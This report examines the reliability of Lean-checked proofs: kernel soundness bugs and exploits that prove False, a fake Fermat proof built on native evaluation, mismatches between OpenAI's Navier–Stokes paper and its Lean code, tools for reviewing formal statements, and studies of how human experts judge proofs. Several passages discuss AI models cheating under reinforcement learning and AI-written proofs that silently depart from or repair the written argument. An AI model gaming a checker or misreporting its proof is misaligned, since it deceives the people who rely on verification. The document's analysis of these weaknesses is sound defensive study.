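| 4.32.2, 28 July | Kernel's treatment of nested inductive types | An up-to-date nanoda |
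| 4.33.0, 10 August | Kernel's test for types that may turn out to be propositions | A second kernel, such as nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Kernel's store of earlier equality tests | nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Kernel's test of whether an expression is a proposition | Probably the kernel Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Memory management in the program that runs Lean | Any kernel that does not run on it |
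| 4.34.0, 14 September | Compiled code for cutting up strings | The list of axioms |

Patrick Hulin found the first of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026), a malicious program can exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted. Comparator was not affected because it replays the proof separately from the submitted code.

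Lean's notes on version 4.33.0 list 12 changes to the kernel, including the two July repairs. Only two of the 12 fix soundness bugs that affected users of comparator: the Collatz bug and the fault in the third row of the table. Three more fix soundness bugs that did not affect those users, and another fixes a possible soundness bug. The other six are precautions or repairs with no known effect on soundness.

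Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported the three faults repaired in version 4.33.1. The first involved the kernel's equality test, which does not recognise every true equality. The kernel could confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. This is harmless by itself, but the kernel also grouped together expressions it had found equal, so its answer for A and C depended on which comparisons it had already made. According to Lean's notes on version 4.33.1 (2026), a crafted input used this to produce a recursor whose type and computation rule did not match, and then a proof of `False`. An OpenAI agent then built two different exploits, and nanoda caught both.

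The second fault is more worrying for anyone who relies on two kernels, because the false proof it allowed also passed nanoda. When the official kernel could not determine whether an expression was a proposition, it treated the expression as not being one instead of rejecting it, and so skipped a safeguard.

The third fault was outside the kernel's logic, in code that counts how many places in memory refer to an object. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, corrupt the memory and use the corruption to prove `False`. The same release stopped using versions of GMP older than 6.3.0, because bugs in them could make Lean compute wrong results in rare cases. Until then, Lean's portable Linux releases had contained GMP 6.1.2.

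All three of Selsam's exploits need deliberately constructed input, according to Lean's notes on version 4.34.0. The bugs therefore give little reason to doubt theorems that mathematicians wrote in the ordinary way, but they matter much more for unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which Lean's developers class as malicious.

### When compiled code and the logic disagree

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported a contradiction that did not involve a kernel bug. Anthropic had announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a fake proof short enough to fit in a screenshot, with Lean's blue ticks. The researchers came across the fault while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

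The fake proof uses native evaluation, which relies on compiled code. Lean's logical definition of cutting a piece from a string gave an empty string when the position was enormous, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and nonempty. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

A user who printed the axioms would have seen an extra one, which records that the proof relies on the compiler being correct. External checkers cannot verify such proofs because they have no access to the compiler. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside certain well-tested tactics. But if an untrusted proof uses it freely, the trusted base then includes every place where a library replaces a definition with faster code.

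Compiled code matters even more when Lean verifies software rather than mathematics. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026) describes random tests on a verified implementation of the compression library zlib. The tests revealed a buffer overflow (an access beyond the memory set aside for some data) in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The correctness proof covered the zlib code but not the runtime.

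### Correct proofs that a kernel rejects

Because the kernel's equality test misses some true equalities, the kernel can reject a correct proof that relies on one. The proof's author can usually get around this by adding an intermediate step. Limits on computing resources cause other rejections. Before version 4.33.0, the depth of reasoning the kernel could handle depended on the computer's memory layout, so a proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. The depth limit is now fixed by default, and users can raise it. Since version 4.33.1, the kernel also rejects any number that takes more than 128 megabytes to store, unless the user changes that limit.

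One kernel can reject a valid proof that another accepts. On 28 November 2026, Lean's Kernel Arena, a public website that runs many kernels on the same tests, had 150 valid proofs. The official kernel, version 4.35.0, accepted all of them. Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean, accepted the whole of Mathlib but rejected seven of the 150, including a 1.5-gigabyte test named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. A rejection by a second kernel is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that the theorem is false.

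The Arena also contains 30 borderline tests on which a kernel may give either answer. For some of them, Lean's rules do not determine whether two unusual expressions should count as equal, and kernels that disagree on those tests may both be sound.

### Repairs, more kernels and verified kernels

Lean's developers fixed these bugs quickly. The Collatz fix took one hour. For the memory-safety part of the string fault, a developer proposed a patch about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported it, and the team merged it roughly three hours after the report. The disagreement with the logical definition took five days to fix. These repairs only protect proofs checked with the new version, so anyone who accepted an untrusted proof under an older kernel has to check it again.

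Rechecking takes fairly little computing time. The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes to check Mathlib on the Arena's standardised measure of processor time, nanoda takes 16 minutes, and nano-lean, the fastest kernel, takes 63 seconds.

More kernels also mean more chances to notice a fault. In a June talk on who verifies AI-written work, Lean (2026) said the Arena invites anyone to submit a kernel because disagreements between two independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. By the end of November the Arena was running 36 entries, in languages that included COBOL, TeX and assembly. Some are variants of the same program, so not all 36 are independent. Twenty-five of them accepted all of Mathlib.

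The Arena also has 97 invalid proofs that every kernel should reject. The official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean rejected all 97, but nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one, and one entry accepted six. A carelessly chosen second kernel can therefore add little protection. A good score is still limited evidence, because some of the tests reproduce bugs already found. One of these tests, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, supplies a false rule for induction on whole numbers. A kernel will accept the rule if it compares the rule with itself instead of working out the correct one independently, as nanoda did until its developers fixed the bug.

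Since version 4.33.1, Lean's official kernel has also tested the recursors it generates, and it rejects any whose computation rule returns a result of the wrong type. Breitner has built another checker, lean-inductive-models, which translates inductive types into simpler forms before checking them. It caught both exploits of the equality fault, and in November it gave the expected answer on all 247 of the Arena's valid and invalid proofs.

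A stronger remedy is a kernel that has itself been proved correct. Candle, which Kumar helped to write, is a checker for the logic of HOL Light. It has a machine-checked proof of soundness that extends down to its machine code. Kumar's company uses Candle, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison with Lean. Candle cannot read Lean proofs directly because the two systems have different logics. Its users also still have to trust the hardware and the proof assistant that checked Candle's soundness proof.

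Lean4Lean is meant to give Lean something similar. Mario Carneiro and others are still working on a proof in Lean that Lean4Lean follows the rules of Lean's logic, and inductive types are one of the main parts missing. Lean4Lean also shared the Collatz bug, because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency, so even a finished Lean4Lean would need a further assumption to show that Lean's rules never lead to a contradiction.

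### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 two specialists bet $256 on whether an AI-generated false proof will fool Lean experts for at least 48 hours. To count, the proof must appear within a year, claim a significant result and pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it on the Lean community's chat forum. The flaw may be an exploited bug or a subtle error in the statement.

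The one who expects it to happen has worked in formal methods and computer security. He argues mainly that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success, consistently produces models that cheat. AI companies have a strong incentive to train models this way on Lean, because it clearly accepts or rejects each proof. He says it is unclear whether OpenAI's kernel bugs came from a deliberate search or from models cheating during training. His experience in security also makes him doubt that anyone can find every flaw in advance, since some attacks exploit the physics of the computer chip.

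His opponent, a Lean programmer who reviews code for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more kernel bugs and cheating, but he thinks experts will catch a false proof quickly once they look at it. They can inspect a Lean proof in many ways, and an exploit that passes one test often fails another. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz proof produces an error when written as ordinary source code, and a program could test every definition in a proof this way. Code that tampers with Lean has to call distinctive functions, which investigators can find with a text search. Because comparator exports proofs as plain data, they can also examine a suspicious proof without running the attacker's code. He worries most about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, since a language model can produce 100 million lines.

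The first specialist seems to have the better side of this bet. Almost nobody expects the Collatz conjecture to be false, so reviewers had a strong reason to look for a trick. A false proof of something experts already believe would attract less suspicion, and 48 hours is a short time to search millions of lines. The bet also covers errors in the statement, which tests for kernel exploits do little to catch, and the Lean programmer concedes that he has said little about those errors. But the first specialist can win only if somebody eventually finds the flaw, so a false proof that nobody ever exposed would count as a win for the Lean programmer.

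## Does the formally checked statement say what was claimed?

A bug-free kernel would still accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Formalising a result means translating it from ordinary mathematical language into a formal one, and the formalisation is *faithful* if it has the same mathematical content as its source. It can fail to be faithful in two ways. In a *statement mismatch*, the formal theorem differs from the intended one, so the original claim may be false even though Lean accepted a similar-looking theorem. In a *proof mismatch*, the formal theorem is the intended one, but its proof differs from the written one, which Lean has not checked and which may contain errors.

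### How Lean can accept the wrong theorem

In Lean, the meaning of an operation depends on the type of number it acts on. The natural numbers 0, 1, 2, ... include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 when both are natural numbers. Suppose an encoder declares the x in the cubic as a natural number and drops the condition x ≥ −1, which every natural number satisfies. At x = 1, Lean evaluates x³ − x² − x + 1 from left to right as 1 − 1 = 0, then 0 − 1 = 0, then 0 + 1 = 1. Over the real numbers, the polynomial is 0 at x = 1. Because the last step always adds 1 to a natural number, Lean accepts a proof that this version of p(x) is at least 1 for every x.

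Division has similar conventions. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of formalising 3/2 = 1.5. If an AI leaves out the type, Lean treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers and discards the remainder, so the theorem becomes 3/2 = 1 and has a valid proof. For real numbers, Lean keeps the fraction but defines division by zero as 0. So 1/p(x) ≥ 0 is a theorem in Lean for every x ≥ −1, including x = −1 and x = 1, where ordinary mathematics leaves 1/p(x) undefined. These conventions save experienced users a lot of work, but Lean doesn't warn an author who needs 1/p(x) to exist that it is undefined at those points.

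A missing condition can also cause vacuous success, as contradictory assumptions did with the SMT solver. A function f is strictly increasing if f(x) < f(y) whenever x < y. If the encoder forgets "whenever x < y", the hypothesis becomes f(x) < f(y) for all x and y. Taking y = x gives f(x) < f(x), so no function satisfies it. Constructing an example that satisfies the hypotheses guards against this. Lean will accept f(x) = x under the correct definition, but the user will find no example under the faulty one.

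### Wrong formalisations in practice

Yanahama and Sannai cite an analysis by Wu and colleagues (2022) of 150 failed formalisations, in which mismatched definitions were the most common failure. The other patterns they list are missing or extra assumptions, a substituted goal, errors in the order or scope of "for all" and "there exists", and a default type that changes the meaning, as in 3/2 = 1. They also cite Alexeev (2025), who reported many wrong formalisations of open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Some mixed up variables or boundaries, some lacked assumptions that mathematicians leave unstated, and some restated the problem so loosely that it became a different one. Errors in open problems are particularly risky because the faulty version may be much easier, and an AI can then claim to have solved a problem that is still open.

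The largest case so far is Meta's announcement in spring 2026 that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. Meta reported in its paper that the AI had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote the response on the Lean community's forum, where Jack McCarthy said he could not find one of these formalisations without a fatal error and put the true share at 0 per cent. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry material, where Meta claimed about 60 per cent, and found that the AI had proved exactly the results that were already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

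These forum comments cover only parts of the collection, so they do not give an error rate for all 26 books. But Lean experts quickly found errors that Meta's system had missed when it checked its translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI models.

### A correct proof in place of a wrong one

For the cubic, Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a Lean proof from an argument containing the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned code that Lean accepts, but the code uses the correct multiplicities instead. This is a proof mismatch but not a statement mismatch, because the code states the intended theorem.

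The same can happen to a correct argument. Another of their examples is the theorem that if A is a real symmetric matrix (aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ), the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. The user's proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, with entries λᵢ, so the sum becomes the sum of the λᵢ². GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof leaves out the change of basis. It writes the sum as the total of all the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ and uses symmetry to turn each product into aᵢⱼ². Both proofs are correct, but Lean did not check the user's.

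Careful formalisation can expose errors in a written argument. Yanahama and Sannai mention that Tooby-Smith (2026) found an error in a widely cited theoretical physics paper by formalising it in Lean. An AI that only has to get a proof accepted can repair such an error without reporting it.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, and released a written proof and a formalisation in Lean.

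Most mathematicians have had to rely on the Lean check. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave them confidence in the result. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they have had much less success with the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting. So it matters whether the Lean check also covers the paper's argument.

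Bastounis and colleagues compared the two by hand at two places and found mismatches at both. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function F(y₁, y₂) that repeats with period 1 in each variable and has average 0. Let N be the operator

N = (√2 − 1)∂₁ + ∂₂,

where ∂₁ and ∂₂ are the derivatives in the two variables, and let N⁻¹F be the solution φ of Nφ = F with average 0. The lemma bounds the size of this solution. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. The two versions are

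- in the paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄,
- in Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅,

where C and K may depend on m but not on F. The Lean version is weaker, because it needs control of one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion.

The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up a series. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Applying N⁻¹ divides each wave's coefficient by a number that may be small, but never smaller than a constant times 1/(1 + |k|). The division therefore costs one factor of 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives costs m more. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). The terms of the series are then at most a constant times

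(1 + |k|)^(m + 1 − (m + 4)) = (1 + |k|)^(−3).

In two dimensions such a sum converges whenever the exponent is below −2, so m + 4 derivatives are enough. The Lean proof requires m + 5 because it uses a general lemma about a series with exponent −4. Several related results in the code also require m + 5.

The short calculation above supports the paper's stronger estimate, so this mismatch gives no reason to suspect the paper. Lean checked only the weaker estimate, which was enough for the final theorem. A mathematician who uses the stronger estimate in other work has to rely on the paper, without a Lean check.

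The other mismatch goes deeper. It occurs in a proof that two solutions with certain properties must be the same. Let w be the difference between their velocities and π the difference between their pressures. The proof multiplies by a weight χ that equals 1 inside a ball of radius R and falls to 0 further out, and it has to bound the integral of π w·∇χ, where ∇χ is the gradient of the weight. Let B measure the size of w under this kind of weighting, and let A measure the size of its gradient. The bounds are

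- in the paper: (C/R)·[(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)],
- in Lean: C·[(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)],

where the constants need not be equal and do not depend on R. The last terms agree, but only the Lean bound contains A. The paper has an inequality that bounds B in terms of A, but removing A from the Lean bound would need an inequality in the opposite direction. Neither bound therefore follows easily from the other.

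Both proofs express the pressure through operators called Riesz transforms. The paper cites a known theorem about how these operators act on functions for which |f|^(3/2) has a finite integral. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about functions whose square has a finite integral, together with a Sobolev inequality, which bounds the size of a function by the size of its gradient and so introduces A. The Lean result is stronger than the paper's in one respect, because it holds at every time rather than almost every time. But Lean's check would not have revealed an error in how the paper applied the theorem it cites.

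Finding a lemma in the code that resembles the one in the paper isn't enough either, because the proof of the final theorem may not use it. Bastounis and colleagues found such an unused lemma, another version of the pressure bound that Lean checks.

### What the comparison leaves open

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's paper is correct. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other proof. After a preliminary look, they also expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They invite others to test this prediction.

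Two mismatches are not enough to show how common the problem is in a 166-page paper, especially since the team examined these places closely because it already had concerns about them. Checking them by hand took a long time. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra about each place, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes. But in each question the team named the lemma or bound and said it was concerned about the translation. The model's success is therefore weak evidence of how many mismatches it would find unprompted, or how often it would report one that does not exist.

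OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, told the newspaper that he thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem but differs from the paper. The two sides therefore seem to disagree more about what OpenAI had promised than about the facts. According to the Lean repository, the code formalises the "results presented in" the paper, which is compatible with a different proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the code as a formalisation of the argument, which is what many readers would expect. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one, and a referee still needs to check the other.

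A formal theorem can match the official wording of a problem without answering what mathematicians wanted to know. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on faithful translation. They imagine a textbook with a computer program that lists all polynomials in k + 1 variables with whole-number coefficients. For one of these polynomials, q(n, x₁, ..., xₖ), the book defines s as the smallest natural number n for which q(n, x₁, ..., xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(s + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

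The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if the equation has no solution for some n. If there is no such n, the remark refers to a number that does not exist, and a faithful translator has to refuse to translate it. The theorem is that for k ≥ 9, no program can always decide whether such an n exists, even with access to a solution of the halting problem, the undecidable problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. That access would help the program rule out infinitely many possible solutions for any single n, but if every n has a solution, the program must also check infinitely many values of n. Definitions with more alternations of "for all" and "there exists" make the problem harder still, with no finite limit on the level of difficulty.

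Trying translations until Lean accepts one does not solve the problem. Take q = x₁ + x₂ − n. Every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so s does not exist. But Lean's library function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. An AI that uses this function gets s = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The theorem applies only to a translator that always returns either a faithful translation or a correct refusal for every polynomial on the list. It does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "inconclusive", or one that works well on the definitions mathematicians ordinarily use. A translator could also state the identity with the explicit condition that s exists, which says less than the textbook does but shows readers exactly what remains to be settled. The theorem does not explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches either. A simpler explanation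 is that an AI can write code that Lean accepts but that does not follow the written argument.

### A verified program that still crashed

The same gap appears when people verify software. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, the zlib implementation from the previous section, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that if the program compresses any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompresses the result, it gets the original data back.

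Taken alone, this round-trip theorem guarantees less than it may seem to. It would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned every file unchanged. Other lean-zip proofs cover the compression format and its checksums. But the round-trip theorem applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send the decompressor any file.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent running the tests, would not know that the code was verified. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the application code, which is strong evidence that verification worked where the agents had applied it. The two faults they found were in code that the proofs did not cover.

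One fault was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. A 156-byte file can record the size of its compressed data as several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed. The standard unzip program first compares the recorded size with the actual size of the file.

The other fault was the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. On a 64-bit machine, sizes wrap around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and then tries to read up to n bytes into them.

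A theorem about archives could have ruled out the crash in lean-zip, and a reader of the list of proved theorems could have noticed that none covered archives. No theorem about lean-zip's own code could have ruled out the runtime fault.

### Finding the definitions that people must read

Pollack pointed out that somebody has to read a formal theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on, but not the lemmas in its proof. Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Atlas, finds those definitions automatically. It represents a project as a network linking each theorem or definition to the items it uses, and separates the items used in a theorem's statement from those used only in its proof.

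The tool starts from a chosen theorem and follows every link except those that come only from a theorem's proof. It follows links from the body of a definition because changing the body changes the definition's meaning. It also lists every axiom. If a reader finds everything on the resulting list correct, and Lean's standard library and Mathlib are also correct, the chosen theorem has its intended meaning.

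For the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement, this reduced 227 items to 14. The next table shows the reductions for the main theorems that Yanahama and Sannai selected in six projects.

| Project | Theorems | Range of reductions | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 8 | 99.1–99.7% | 99.5% |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 9 | 88.1–99.7% | 96.2% |
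| Brownian motion | 5 | 89.1–99.0% | 94.4% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 | 30.4–96.8% | 59.8% |
| PhysLib (theoretical physics) | 5 | 37.0–96.0% | 69.0% |
| XMSS (digital signatures) | 5 | 11.1–51.1% | 27.3% |

The tool most reduces the number of items to check when a theorem has a long proof but a simple statement. For one version of the prime number theorem, it reduced 309 items to 1, the theorem itself, because Mathlib already defines everything in the statement. The reduction is smallest in the signature project, where much of the content is in the definitions.

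Yanahama and Sannai point out that a shorter list doesn't necessarily reduce reading time in proportion. Fourteen difficult definitions may take longer to read than 200 routine lemmas. They also did not test how many wrong definitions reviewers catch with the tool. Because the list leaves out Lean's own library, it would not include the conventions for subtraction and division that caused problems at the start of this section. A reviewer has to know those conventions and notice where the statement uses them.

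Lean Atlas also does not address proof mismatches. The two Navier–Stokes estimates are steps in a proof, so it would remove them from the list.

### Back-translation and equivalence tests

In back-translation, a person or model that has not seen the original statement translates the formal version into ordinary language, and someone compares the result with the original. This would probably catch the faulty cubic theorem, which would be translated as a claim about every natural number x. It might still miss the unusual subtraction, because a translator could write "x³ minus x²" without explaining what "minus" means.

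Bastounis and colleagues object that a back-translation must itself be checked, and that somebody must then confirm that its reasoning matches the original. They argue this in principle and did not measure how many errors the method catches. Back-translation is therefore not a guarantee, but it may still help a reader who does not know Lean notice a wrong condition in plain English.

An equivalence test uses a program to try to prove that two formal versions of a claim, perhaps written by different people, imply each other. For the cubic, one version might use x³ − x² − x + 1 and the other (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's `ring` tactic can prove that the expressions are equal, so the two theorems make the same claim.

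The test doesn't work if the program is allowed to prove the two statements separately, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. Bastounis and colleagues compare "there are infinitely many odd numbers" with "there are infinitely many primes". These mean different things, but a program that can prove both can also prove them equivalent. The test is more informative if the program is allowed only simple rewriting, or if the claim is an open problem that it cannot yet prove. Even then, if two encoders make the same mistake, their statements will be equivalent but wrong.

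Yanahama and Sannai cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found that neither checking logical validity nor measuring overlap in wording with BLEU detects differences in meaning.

### Tying a formal proof to the written one

A proof mismatch is easier to detect if the formal file must contain the main steps of the written proof. Before an AI starts on the proof, someone can write each important lemma as a separate Lean statement and require the AI to prove each one. In the cubic example, one of those statements would be p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and Lean would reject any attempted proof of it. For the Navier–Stokes paper, the statements would include the estimate with m + 4 derivatives.

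This replaces a comparison of proofs with several comparisons of statements, which are easier to review. It requires more reading, since somebody must check each statement and the definitions behind it. An AI could still prove a lemma differently from the paper, but the lemma would at least be true as written.

*Unit* (Coquand, 2026) describes a small proof checker without tactics. To check whether two expressions are equal, it first compares the names they use, and replaces a name with its definition only when necessary. It can report which names it replaced at each step. The author writes a detailed informal proof that mentions each definition where the argument uses it, then compares this proof with the report. If the checker used a definition that the text never mentions, the formal step may not match the written one.

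In one development, a single declaration opened definitions 3,708 times because different statements used different constructions of the same groups. Using one construction throughout reduced this to 447. Coquand regards the reports only as evidence. An unexpected opening may be a technical detail within the same argument, and a report can match the text when the formal proof uses a different argument or the statement was wrongly translated. Unit also has its own language, so it cannot analyse OpenAI's Lean code directly. Coquand has used it on developments with more than 30,000 declarations, which suggests the approach works for substantial mathematics, but no study has measured how many proof mismatches such reports would reveal.

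## How well do human experts detect invalid proofs?

Lean has checked a proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem but not all of the argument in the paper, so people still have to read that argument. Most published mathematics has no formal version and depends entirely on human reading. A reviewer who accepts a proof may have reconstructed every step or may have found nothing suspicious, and the verdict doesn't show which.

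### How mathematicians read a proof

Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs. To check a step, they sometimes constructed a rigorous argument of their own, sometimes reasoned informally, and sometimes tried the step on an example. They also read differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written the proof.

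A reviewer of the cubic argument would probably start with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1. The polynomial is positive for large x, and a few sample values give no reason to doubt the claim. The reviewer would then check the key step, the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². A rough sketch would expose the error. A curve touches the axis at a double root and crosses it at a single one, so with these factors the curve would cross at 1 and be negative just to the left of it, which contradicts the claim. But a reviewer who already believes the claim and sees that the factorisation has the correct two roots could easily skip the sketch.

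Reputation also affects how closely people read. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. Most said they read published proofs for insight, not to check them. They commonly relied on the reputation of the author and the journal, worked through examples and concentrated on the main ideas. They gave substantially different answers about refereeing. Relying on reputation saves time when the author and a referee have already checked the details, but it is riskier with an AI-generated manuscript, whose first reviewer may also be the first person to read it closely.

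### Experts disagree even about short proofs

Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge an argument from first-year calculus. It was meant to prove that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c. For every power k other than −1, the usual rule gives

∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c.

As k approaches −1, xᵏ approaches 1/x and the fraction on the right approaches ln x. The argument's conclusion is that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c.

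The conclusion is true, but the argument assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is not always the case. For example, the function that equals n between 0 and 1/n and 0 elsewhere has integral 1 for every n, but at each point it approaches 0 as n grows. Swapping the limit and the integral is valid for xᵏ, and a sentence about uniform convergence would justify it.

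About a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the proof and the rest rejected it. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident. When the researchers showed those who had accepted it an objection raised by other mathematicians, most did not change their verdict. The disagreement therefore came more from different views about how much a proof may leave to the reader than from overlooking the gap. A false acceptance rate for human reviewers is hard to define because experts can agree on what an argument leaves out and still disagree about whether it is valid.

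*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012), an earlier eye-tracking experiment, found that mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often than undergraduates did, as if looking for the unstated reason that connects one line to the next. Undergraduates spent proportionally more time on surface features. But the mathematicians also disagreed about whether some short proofs were valid.

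More recent figures come from people grading AI output. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 11 graduate-level proof problems in graph theory. Each model answered every problem twice, once given only the question and once also told to reason step by step, for a total of 55 answers per condition. Three people with long experience of grading graduate mathematics marked every answer 0, 0.5 or 1 without knowing which model had written it. Each grader then converted their own marks into verdicts of correct or incorrect.

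The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (a − e)/(1 − e).

Here a is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and e is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. For the three pairs of graders, κ was 0.57, 0.69 and 0.77 on the bare questions and 0.48, 0.52 and 0.83 on the step-by-step answers. Suppose two graders each accept a quarter of the answers, which is close to the actual average for the bare questions. Then e = 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. A κ of 0.48 would mean that they disagree on about 11 of the 55 answers, and a κ of 0.83 that they disagree on three or four.

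The graders had a reference solution for every problem, unlike a referee of a new theorem. They still reported difficulty finding the core argument in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers, which averaged 3,976 words, or 7,611 when the model was told to reason step by step. GPT-5's answers averaged 243 and 310 words under the same two conditions. The study has no verdict more authoritative than the graders' own, so it measures how often they disagree, not how often they accept an invalid proof.

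### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

The best-known case of mathematicians accepting an invalid proof is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. It stood until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890.

Kempe considered a smallest map that needs five colours. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours, so he shrank one such region to a point, coloured the rest with four colours and tried to put the region back. The difficult case is when the region's five neighbours use all four colours, for example red, blue, red, green and yellow in order around it, because one of those colours must then be freed for the region.

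Kempe's tool was a swap. Start from one region, collect everything that can be reached from it through regions of two chosen colours, and exchange those two colours throughout the collection. The colouring remains valid. If no chain of blue and green regions joins the blue neighbour to the green one, a swap turns the blue neighbour green and frees blue. The same works with blue and yellow. If both chains exist, they act as fences:

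1. The blue–green chain separates the second red neighbour from the yellow one, so a red–yellow swap can turn that red neighbour yellow.
2. The blue–yellow chain separates the first red neighbour from the green one, so a red–green swap can turn that red neighbour green.
3. After both swaps, no neighbour is red, and the missing region can be red.

Each swap is valid on its own, but Kempe did not show that both are valid together. The two fences can cross at a blue region. A yellow region in the first swap may then border a green region in the second, and both turn red. Heawood published a map on which this happens.

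Testing the theorem on examples could not have revealed the error, because the theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer in 1976, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq in 2005. To find the error, a reader had to test Kempe's procedure on a map complicated enough for the fences to cross. Peter Guthrie Tait's different proof of 1880 was also wrong, and it also lasted eleven years before Julius Petersen pointed out the flaw.

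### The Kepler conjecture

Kempe's readers missed an error in a few pages, but the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture could not even finish checking it. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74.05 per cent. Hales announced the proof, part of which was by his student Samuel Ferguson, in 1998. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and some 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

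The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After several years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but that they could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. Their check of the whole proof was therefore inconclusive, but the journal published the paper in 2005. The 99 per cent figure was the referees' level of confidence, not a measured error rate.

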